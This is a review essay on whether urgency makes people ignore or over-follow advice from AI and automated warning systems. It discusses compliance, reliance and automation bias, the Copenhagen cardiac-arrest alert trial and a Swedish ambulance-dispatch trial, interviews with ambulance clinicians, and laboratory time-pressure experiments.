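# Whether urgency makes people ignore AI advice

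## What counts as ignoring AI advice

An advisory system is a machine that recommends or warns and leaves the action to a person. Examples include a hospital computer that flags a dangerous prescription, a cockpit voice that tells a pilot to climb, and a dashboard light that warns of a braking car ahead. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long asked when people follow such systems. Urgency matters because many of these systems are built for emergencies, when a hurried person may disregard a correct warning or obey a wrong one without checking it.

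The evidence looks contradictory. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that participants with less time relied more on an automated aid to spot targets in a simulated drone task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that pathologists moved further towards an AI's estimate when they worked against a clock. Studies of real workplaces, however, often report that nobody acts on alerts. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, note from earlier research that people in medical emergencies often disregard tools that seem cumbersome or slow, or that they do not trust. Experiments also conflict with each other, as Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. Both problems also occur outside emergencies. *A Framework of Automation Use*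 (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the finding that people often under-use automated aids and also often over-rely on them.

Some of the machines in this literature are not AI in the current sense. Hou and colleagues reserve "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and use "automation" for machines that carry out fixed procedures. They concede that the boundary blurs, since some ambulance tools mix learned and rule-based parts, and people used to call older rule-based medical software AI. Many hospital drug alerts and the collision-avoidance instructions in airliners are based on fixed rules. Evidence about them still bears on AI because people face much the same problem with both: a message that is only sometimes right interrupts their work, and they have little time to check it. But a pilot can learn what triggers a fixed rule and so anticipate its mistakes, while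 a trained model can fail on cases that look easy to its user. Findings about whether people notice an alert should therefore carry over well, though findings about how much they believe it may carry over less well.

### Hurry, stakes and workload

Time pressure means having less time than the decision would normally take. Stakes are how much is lost if the decision is wrong. Workload is how much other work competes for the person's attention. People call all three "urgent", but they can easily occur separately. Two friends playing blitz chess have time pressure but nothing to lose. A patient with two weeks to choose between cancer treatments has high stakes and no great hurry. A receptionist with several ringing phones has a heavy workload even if every call is trivial.

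Real emergencies combine time pressure with other conditions. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review, describes pilots who must carry out rarely practised procedures correctly, often with high workload, little time and ambiguous indications. When a pilot in that position misses a warning, we cannot tell from the incident alone which condition was to blame. An experiment can separate these conditions. Rosbach and colleagues had the same pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in images, half of them under a time limit, so time pressure varied while the stakes stayed the same. The drawback is that the stakes were low throughout, since it was a web experiment and no patient was waiting for the answer.

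The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Hou and colleagues, citing other studies of people working with AI, report that people rely more on the AI's suggestion when they have little time to look at a case before seeing it. When they have ample time afterward, they can evaluate the suggestion and are less likely to agree blindly. A deadline can therefore keep people from forming their own opinion, checking the AI's, or both.

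Stress is a person's reaction to such conditions. According to Hou and colleagues, whether it helps or harms depends on whether the clinician feels able to meet the demands. A countdown on a laboratory screen and a cardiac arrest in a stairwell may allow the same number of seconds but produce very different amounts of stress.

### Five events behind one log entry

Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. An hour later, the electronic record contains no order for them. At least five different things could have happened, but someone auditing the log will probably count this as an ignored alert.

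The staff may never have noticed the message, in which case it had no chance to persuade them. Hou and colleagues list failures of this kind in ambulance work: a crew member does not hear the radio during a busy spell, or does not see the patient's vital signs worsening while concentrating on a procedure.

A doctor may have noticed the AI's message too late, when the patient was already on the way to intensive care and another team had taken over the decision.

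The doctor may also have read the alert in time, examined the patient, decided that the fever came from that day's surgery, and judged the alert wrong. This is the only one of the five cases in which someone considered the advice and rejected it, and the doctor may well have been right.

Some doctors agreed with the advice but could not act on it, because the nurses could not get a line into a vein or the only person authorised to prescribe was in an operating theatre.

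Finally, the doctor may have decided on antibiotics before the alert appeared, told a nurse to start them, closed the alert unread and left the paperwork until morning. The log then records a dismissal even though the patient got the treatment the software recommended.

Each case needs a different fix. A more prominent alert would help the staff who never saw it, and an earlier one would help the doctor who saw it too late. Neither change would help the ward that could not find a vein. The doctor who disagreed needs a more accurate alert or a reason to believe this one. The doctor who had already acted needs no fix, except perhaps fewer interruptions.

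Urgency also affects these events unequally. With less time, staff will miss more alerts, see more of them too late and more often lack the means to act, even if their opinion of the machine has not changed. Laboratory experiments tend to remove these obstacles, because the advice is on the screen in front of participants and they can act on it with a keypress. The results mostly reflect whether participants believe the advice. So it can be true both that staff on a hectic ward leave more alerts unheeded and that hurried volunteers agree with the advice more often.

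### Compliance, reliance and the errors they lead to

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting as the system directs when it gives an alert or a recommendation, as when a family leaves the house because the smoke alarm sounds. Reliance is taking no precaution when the system is silent, as when a family goes to bed without checking the stove because the alarm is quiet. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, use "automation reliance" to mean following the AI's advice in general.

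An override is a recorded decision to dismiss an alert or act against it. The record usually shows only that someone pressed a button, not that they considered the alert. When software requires a click to reach the next screen, it also records overrides by people who haven't read the alert.

How often people should comply depends on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. This share can be low even for a good detector. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, a system that flags 9 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the healthy patients produces 9 true alerts and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value is 9/108, or one in twelve. A nurse who dismisses eleven of every twelve alerts may be responding correctly, as long as the dismissed alerts are the false ones.

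Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after many that were false, repeated or unimportant. It differs from a sensible discount because people respond less even to true alerts. False alarms can also reduce people's trust in the absence of an alert. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, gave 60 students blurred grids of digits and asked them to find a 3, with a red cue before the image for "threat" and a green one for "no threat". In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Students whose red cue was right 95% of the time relied on the green cue, but those whose red cue was right only 75% of the time showed no reliance on it. Earlier experiments that Wiczorek and colleagues review found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while missed targets lowered only reliance.

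Their way of measuring compliance deals with an awkward fact, which is that people sometimes do what an alert recommends for reasons of their own. The students also did the task without cues, and this gave a baseline. For each condition Wiczorek and colleagues computed a threshold for declaring a threat:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.69 becomes about 0.5 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Compliance is the threshold without cues minus the threshold after a red cue. Suppose a student without cues reports a threat in 69% of the images that contain one and in 31% of those that do not. The two z values cancel, so the threshold c is 0. After a red cue, the student's rates rise to 84% and 50%, so c is about −0.5 and compliance is about 0.5. A student who answers the same way with and without the cue scores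 zero, even if the answers often match the cue. The causal effect of advice follows the same logic, as it is the difference between what people do with the advice and what the same people would have done without it.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. One of her experiments put 80 students through a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automated monitor that prompted them about events. The monitor failed to prompt them about six events. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the monitor gave instructions that the students' instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92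 times on average, even though Skitka had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the monitor was not.

The students underestimated the monitor's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect, so blind faith does not explain this very well. Students who had the monitor also handled more of the 100 events correctly overall (about 89, against 84 for those without it). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training cannot prevent it. The claim about training may be a little strong, because in a related study by Skitka and her colleagues, training about the bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors.

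### Weight of advice

Compliance suits advice that a person either follows or does not. Much advice is a number, and a person can go part of the way towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist in the study by Rosbach and colleagues might estimate that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, see the AI's figure of 60%, and settle on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If she had stayed at 40%, it would be 0, and the advice would have had no visible influence. If she had moved to 60%, it would be 1. A negative value means that she moved away from the advice, which may be a sign that she distrusts the source.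 For example, a final answer of 35% gives −5 / 20 = −0.25. Values above 1 also occur, when people go past the AI's figure.

People generally give advice less weight than it deserves. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved, on average, about 30% of the distance from their first estimate to the advice, when 50% would generally be reasonable for well-meant and independent advice. They also cite a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI's help, where the average weight was about 0.54, or 54% of the distance. A higher weight isn't necessarily better, because someone who moves all the way to a wrong number also scores 1.

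If the pathologist's first estimate is already 60, the same as the advice, the weight of advice is undefined because the bottom of the fraction is zero. The same problem arises with the doctor who had ordered antibiotics before the alert appeared. The formula also needs a first estimate. Experimenters can ask for one, but it is rarely available in an emergency, since ambulance crews don't write down a provisional answer before looking at the screen. Rosbach and colleagues collected first estimates in a separate session two weeks before the pathologists saw any advice.

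### Borrowing the answer or dropping it

One theoretical prediction is that hurried people accept the AI's answer because it saves effort. A competing prediction is that hurry narrows their attention and makes them rely on habit, so they ignore any advice they would have to read and check.

The case for borrowing starts from the idea that people choose how to decide, trading accuracy against effort. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured effort by counting the elementary steps in a decision, such as reading a value or comparing two of them. In their computer simulations, a method that weighed every piece of information was the most accurate when there was time for it. Under a severe deadline, several shortcuts were more accurate, largely because they needed fewer steps and were further along when time ran out.

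Payne and colleagues watched 16 students choose among gambles whose details were hidden behind boxes on a screen, sometimes with a 15-second limit. Under the limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per decision instead of 35 and spent about half a second on each instead of two thirds. They gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome. They also shifted somewhat towards comparing the gambles one feature at a time, which is a simpler way to choose, though this shift fell just short of statistical significance.

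Nobody advised these students, so applying the finding to AI is an inference, though a natural one. A recommendation takes about the least effort of any information a decision-maker can get, since reading it is a single step that may replace dozens. Skitka and her colleagues attribute automation bias to a general human tendency to take "the road of least cognitive effort", and a person in a hurry has more reason than most to do so.

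The idea that people drop advice under pressure goes back to Easterbrook (1959), who argued in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior* that people in a state of high arousal use a narrower range of the cues around them. They lose cues peripheral to the task before central ones, which can help if the peripheral cues are distractions but hurts if any are important. Habits seem to hold up better. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, while their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. The ambulance clinicians they interviewed spoke of "falling to the level of training". People can carry out a practised routine without much new information, including advice.

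People trying to save effort may avoid automation because using it also takes effort. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied people who flew a simulated scout helicopter alone while typing orders to four other aircraft. The designers expected them to switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type. None of the five followed this pattern. Some flew on autopilot nearly all the time, one hardly ever used it, and the two who alternated did so without regard to the typing. Much of this can be explained by timing. Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, most typing sessions lasted 5 to 15, and a delay in an emergency could mean losing an aircraft. Kirlik's mathematical model of the task suggested that many of these pilots may have been right to leave the autopilot alone. An autopilot takes over a task rather than giving advice, but advice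 also takes time to use. Someone with ten seconds to make a decision has only two left after reading an explanation for eight.

Much therefore depends on where the advice appears and how much effort it takes to use, compared with deciding unaided. A two-word spoken command during a hard and unfamiliar problem takes little effort to use and is difficult to miss, so hurry should make people follow it more. A paragraph in a side panel during a routine they have performed a thousand times takes more effort than deciding unaided and is easy to miss, so hurry should make them skip it. The two predictions differ most for advice between these extremes, where agreement rates alone cannot show which is right. An experiment can distinguish them better by varying the deadline, keeping the display fixed and tracking where people look. Hurried people who borrow the answer will still look at the advice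 and check less of everything else, while those whose attention has narrowed will not look at it at all.

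## Cardiac arrest alerts to emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and someone nearby has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing on the chest to keep the blood moving. Each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 10%, according to *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's public registration of a trial in the city. An emergency dispatcher who recognises the arrest over the phone can talk the caller through CPR while the ambulance is on its way. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copenhagen dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of arrests.

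*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial, run from September 2018 to December 2019, of whether an AI that analysed emergency calls could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. The results are weaker evidence than people often claim when they cite the trial as a case of professionals ignoring a machine that was better than they were.

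### Alerts shown in half of the flagged calls

Nurses and paramedics answer Copenhagen's medical emergency calls. During the trial, software transcribed each call and, every second, estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the estimate passed a fixed threshold, the software showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen in about half of the calls, chosen at random. In the rest, it recorded the time but displayed nothing. The calls without alerts show what dispatchers would have done without the advice.

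Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert. If they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann et al., 2022), which was co-written by two of the people who ran the trial, says that the dispatcher first asked the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and then decided.

Dispatchers could infer very little from the absence of an alert. The model might have detected no sign of cardiac arrest, randomization might have suppressed the alert, or the servers might have been down, as they were for a quarter of all calls. No sensible dispatcher would have relaxed because no alert appeared, so the trial tests compliance (acting on an alert) but provides almost no evidence about reliance (relaxing when there is none).

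After random assignment, Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls, most of them because there had been no arrest. Others were excluded because CPR had begun before anyone phoned or an ambulance crew had witnessed the arrest. This left 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the model had flagged.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
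| Mean time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Mean time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time from start of call to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences that Blomberg and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The article's text gives 93.1% for recognition with alerts, but its table gives 93.7%, which would fit 296 of 316 calls. One sentence also swaps the 296 and the 304. Neither error affects the conclusion.

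When dispatchers saw an alert, they recognised 93% of the flagged arrests, on average 20 seconds after it appeared. When the alert was suppressed, they still recognised 90.5%, on average 22 seconds after it would have appeared. This suggests that dispatchers who saw an alert would have recognised nearly all of the same arrests without it. If the software had shown every alert, an auditor would have lacked this comparison and would probably have praised the dispatchers for their compliance.

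### The arithmetic of false alarms

The software processed 169,049 calls, and 1,110 of them concerned arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The model's sensitivity, the share of arrests it flagged, was 85.0%. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. From these figures:

true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

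More than four in five alerts were false, even though the model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of ordinary calls. Arrests are so rare that even a small error rate on other calls produces more false alerts than true ones. For half of the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.4%. The dispatchers' own specificity was 99.6%, and they were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest, but they recognized only 77.5% of all arrests.

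Blomberg and colleagues worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the suppressed ones. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have obeyed 4,283 false alerts, but in nearly two thirds of those calls they had sent a full cardiac arrest response anyway. The other 1,519 would have led to new full responses, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. This works out to about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, or roughly three extra responses a day across the city.

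This may well be worthwhile. It depends largely on how often the extra ambulance would have been the last one free, and how often the physicians' vehicles, which are presumably scarcer, would have been sent unnecessarily. It also depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived, since recognising an arrest is only the first step in treating it.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often an alert was right when the dispatcher disagreed with it. Excluding the false alerts that drew a full response anyway leaves 1,519 false alerts and the 54 true ones that dispatchers missed or never saw, so about one in 29 was true. This is approximate because some of the 54 patients may have received a full response for another reason. A nurse who had listened to the caller and thought the patient was breathing normally had good grounds to doubt the alert. But asking the caller to check again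 takes seconds, and a one-in-29 chance of cardiac arrest is plenty to justify the question when the patient could otherwise die.

### Did the dispatchers ignore the machine?

Blomberg and colleagues wrote that dispatchers apparently "did not comply with alerts" and regretted not having trained them more. Amann and colleagues went further, writing that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed. They suggested that dispatchers distrusted the system because it raised many false alarms and gave no reasons, so nobody could judge whether a particular alert was right. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds these explanations plausible but points out that no empirical study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

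Dispatchers saw alerts for 318 real arrests and recognised 296 of them, so they ignored at most 22 true alerts, which may leave little to explain. The other 32 of the 54 "extra" arrests were in the group whose alerts the software had suppressed, so dispatchers could not have ignored those alerts. The software recorded whether dispatchers heeded each alert, but the article does not report how many they heeded. In some of the 22 cases, the dispatcher may have seen the alert, asked again about breathing and got a misleading answer.

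The alerts also had very little room to help. Blomberg and colleagues planned for 712 calls, enough to detect a 10-point gain in recognition. That figure was the gap between the model's recognition rate and the dispatchers' in an earlier study. But the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and these turned out to be easier for people to recognise too, probably because the words that raised the model's estimate also worried an experienced nurse. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without an alert. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points, so the gain that the trial was built to detect was impossible.

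What effect do the results leave open? Dispatchers missed 6.9% of arrests with alerts and 9.5% without, a difference of 2.6 points. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, which is a calculation from the published counts and does not appear in the article, gives:

2.6 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.931 × 0.069 / 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 / 336) ≈ 2.6 ± 4.2 points

The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to +6.8 points, so the alerts could have done slight harm or caught about 70% of the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. If alerts had halved the misses, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result.

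The evidence on speed is somewhat firmer. A similar calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts the effect of alerts on recognition time between about 15 seconds faster and 15 seconds slower. Declaring an arrest the moment each alert appeared would have saved about 20 seconds, so the results suggest that dispatchers did not do this. But under the protocol that Amann and colleagues describe, they had to question the caller first. That can easily take 20 seconds if the caller has to put down the phone and look at someone's chest, so a dispatcher could follow the protocol exactly and still be no faster.

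The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, which complicates the comparison. If the alerts taught them what to listen for, or if knowing about the software made them more vigilant, they would have improved on calls without alerts too, and the comparison would hide the benefit. The trial's registration lists this possibility as something to investigate. A big improvement across both groups seems unlikely, since dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the trial and about 75% before it, though the two figures cover different periods.

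Installing a more sensitive model did not produce a large improvement in the trial. This does not show that dispatchers ignored the model, let alone that they did so because they were in a hurry. Every call was urgent, so there are no calmer calls to compare them with.

### Swedish dispatchers with more time

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of them randomised trials. One is the Copenhagen trial. In the other, a Swedish trial reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), the dispatchers clearly followed the advice.

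The Swedish dispatchers instead had to decide which of two or more waiting lower-priority patients would get an ambulance that had become free. The dispatcher ticked the patients' names and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher made the decision after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

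When the mark appeared, dispatchers sent the ambulance the model chose in 80.9% of 660 situations. When it did not, they made the same choice anyway in 54.0% of 585. The advice therefore raised agreement with the model by about 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, by calculation, of roughly 22 to 32. Spangler and colleagues found no evidence that this compliance changed over the nearly four years of the study.

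The dispatchers also seem to have wanted the advice. In 350 cases, they ran a comparison and then repeated it with the same patients before sending any of them an ambulance. In 200 of these cases, the first comparison had been assigned to the group without advice, which is more than expected by chance. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison to try to get the advice.

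It is less certain whether the advice improved the decisions. The ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of situations with advice and 62.5% without, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Picking at random would have achieved 55.7%. Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned sample because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. They warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial somewhat better.

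Two details suggest that these dispatchers accepted the advice more than they weighed it. With advice, they took a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it. They also followed orange marks almost as often as red ones (80.3% against 81.7%), although the model's choice was right 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not. Still, departing from the advice did not help on average. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following it would have raised accuracy to 72.2%.

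Comparing the two trials cannot show whether urgency makes people disregard AI advice, because the trials also differed in other ways. The patients in the Swedish trial waited a median of 45 minutes for an ambulance, so a minute of thought made little difference. But the Swedish dispatchers had also asked for the advice by pressing a button, while the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation with a frightened caller. Following the Swedish advice required no extra ambulance, because one was going to one of the patients anyway, whereas a dispatcher in Copenhagen who followed a false alert would send a crew and a physician to someone who did not need them.

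Advice also had less room to change decisions in Copenhagen than in the Swedish trial. The Swedish dispatchers disagreed with the advice in 46% of situations when it was hidden from them, and showing it removed about 58% of this disagreement. In Copenhagen, recognition of cardiac arrests could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points. It rose by 2.6, or about 27% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval from below zero to about 70%. That interval includes the Swedish figure, so the Copenhagen dispatchers may have been just as responsive, although the comparison is rough because recognising an arrest isn't quite the same as following an alert.

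### Newer models

The Copenhagen model's developers trained and tested it on recordings of calls from 2014, before the large improvements in speech recognition and language models. Zicari and colleagues report that the service put the system into everyday use in the fall of 2020. According to Lee and colleagues, a later evaluation found a positive predictive value of 17.1%, similar to the trial's. They also describe a Swedish evaluation in which a model recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Both evaluations measured the models' performance and could not show whether alerts changed what dispatchers did.

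Better speech recognition does not solve the false-alarm problem. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) built a Norwegian model on OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, and added patients' medical histories. Tested on recorded calls, the model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it flagged 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed. But about one in four calls in the sample was a stroke. The centre in Bergen handles about 56,000 calls a year and was the first to assess roughly 415 strokes a year, so at the same threshold only about 3% of alerts there would be true. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold, and a stricter one would raise this figure but miss more strokes. No operator has yet seen the model's advice during a live call.

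Lee and colleagues found two studies that used large language models, and both relied on simulated calls or scenarios. In one, GPT-4o mini agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which ambulance request was the most urgent. *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, by Fredman and Byrsell, describes how Sweden's emergency call operator has automated the step after recognition. The operator's software sends ambulances to most of the most serious cases without further human action, but only after a dispatcher has classified the call.

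### What ambulance crews expect of AI

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in 2025, and 19 described information getting distorted on its way from the caller to the crew. One recalled, "I've walked into abdominal pains and they've been full cardiac arrest". The clinicians have learned to check everything for themselves. An AI that analyses the same call starts from the same distorted account. Lee and colleagues report that the arrests the Copenhagen model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, language barriers or a caller who said that the patient was breathing normally.

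The clinicians' most common concern about AI was accuracy, which 19 of them raised. Fifteen thought AI might add to their mental load or disrupt their attention, and nine raised liability. One paramedic said of following a wrong recommendation, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". Only four said that using AI might take too long, but the counts include only clinicians who brought up a topic, so the other 21 may well have agreed. The concerns are also mostly predictions, because few of the clinicians had used AI during a call. Most of their experience with it came from studying, preparing training scenarios or writing reports.

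So clinicians seldom gave hurry as their objection, but it makes their other objections more serious. Those who mentioned time were especially concerned about having to verify the AI's output against a source they trusted. A crew that doubts the advice and has no time to check it can't use it, however quickly it arrives. Reliability matters for a similar reason. One clinician predicted that if a device lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again".

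Stress could also keep crews from noticing advice at all. One clinician said that under high pressure "you get tunnel vision" and may miss things that would come out in a calmer conversation. This is close to what Easterbrook's theory predicts, and such tunnel vision would affect accurate and inaccurate alerts alike. Nine of the clinicians feared the opposite, that crews, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on AI too much and lose their skills.

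Some of the uses they suggested would demand little attention in an emergency, such as transcribing speech, logging the time of each treatment and calculating doses. But they also wanted help with diagnosis and a system that would check their work for mistakes.

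## Laboratory experiments on time pressure

The Copenhagen dispatchers had no calm calls to compare with the urgent ones. Experimenters can make that comparison by giving people the same task and the same machine but varying how much time they have. In most such experiments, hurried people follow the machine's advice more, but the increase is often small. Several experiments found no clear effect, and one found that people who had to hurry after seeing the advice followed it less.

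### Drone targets and a reliable aid

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied both the time available and the reliability of the aid in their drone task. Hurried participants depended more on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it otherwise.

Some arithmetic shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose a person accepts the aid's answer in a share f of cases and uses their own judgment in the rest. If the aid is right in a share a of cases and the person in a share p, then:

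overall accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × p

If a person is right 80% of the time alone and an aid is right 95% of the time, accepting the aid's answer in 90% of cases instead of 50% raises overall accuracy from 87.5% to 93.5%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 70% to 62%. These figures assume that the person accepts answers at random. Someone who could tell which answers were wrong would do better, and might be more accurate than the aid.

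Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work by Rice and Keller in which unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried operators tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. The formula predicts this, since people who find the targets easily have little to gain from accepting the aid's answer more often.

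People can keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a 2010 follow-up, tested 72 students at New Mexico State University on a similar task in two sessions, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who worked under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid. They had apparently learned that agreeing with it worked well. Complying made sense with an aid this accurate, but the same habit would lead to more mistakes with a worse one.

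This carry-over also affects how to read other experiments. Many researchers test each person both with and without a deadline, because this takes fewer participants. If people keep following the aid after working under a deadline, such an experiment will underestimate the deadline's effect.

### Luggage, letters and faces

Time pressure does not always bring the benefit that Rice and colleagues found. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe a luggage-screening study in which Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Some participants worked alone, and others had an aid that was either highly reliable or much less so. In the first experiment, the aid advised people before they inspected the X-ray, and having less time worsened performance with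 or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after they had inspected it, and having less time worsened performance only for those working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Later researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this study. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a warning about over-reliance, because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. The study's main results are about accuracy, which can fall because people reject good advice or because they accept bad advice, so these results are poor evidence that hurried people ignore a machine's advice.

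In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the experimenters tracked their mouse movements to measure how much of it they searched. Time pressure made participants worse at detecting targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. Participants with the aid did worse than the aid alone.

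Hurried participants seem to have used the aid's answer rather than ignored it. If they had ignored it, they should have become worse at the task, as the unaided participants did. They also searched less, but this is weaker evidence because anyone with less time will search less.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American participants, recruited online, to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as border officers do. Participants saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After the faces disappeared, they gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either response. Hua and colleagues had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

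Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for 10 seconds. The system's help also improved accuracy most when viewing time was shortest. Based on the published averages, accuracy rose from about 63% to 78% with 2 seconds and from about 68% to 80% with 10. All these scores were well below the 92.3% participants would have achieved by copying the system every time.

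Time pressure may have hardly increased participants' willingness to defer to the system. Those who had 2 seconds made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right. Dividing the share of answers changed by the share of first answers that were wrong gives about 0.48 for 2 seconds and 0.46 for 10. This ratio is rough, because the system was wrong on two pairs in each condition, but it suggests that much of the apparent extra reliance came from having more mistakes to correct. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that hurried participants had more opportunities to change their answers.

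Hua and colleagues had also predicted that hurried participants would accept more of the system's mistakes, but they found no statistically significant increase. Accuracy on the pairs that the system got wrong fell by 44% after people saw its verdict in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. With only two such pairs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, the same team found the predicted pattern but no statistically significant effects, despite a large sample. They suspect that those participants were already too accurate for the system to help them much.

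### Advice before or after a first answer

Hurry can have opposite effects depending on which part of the decision it shortens. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) asked people to solve spatial reasoning problems and estimate counts. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately varied the time before the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. Participants with longer to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, while the effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. This is fairly direct evidence that hurry can make people disregard AI advice, at least when they already have their own answer.

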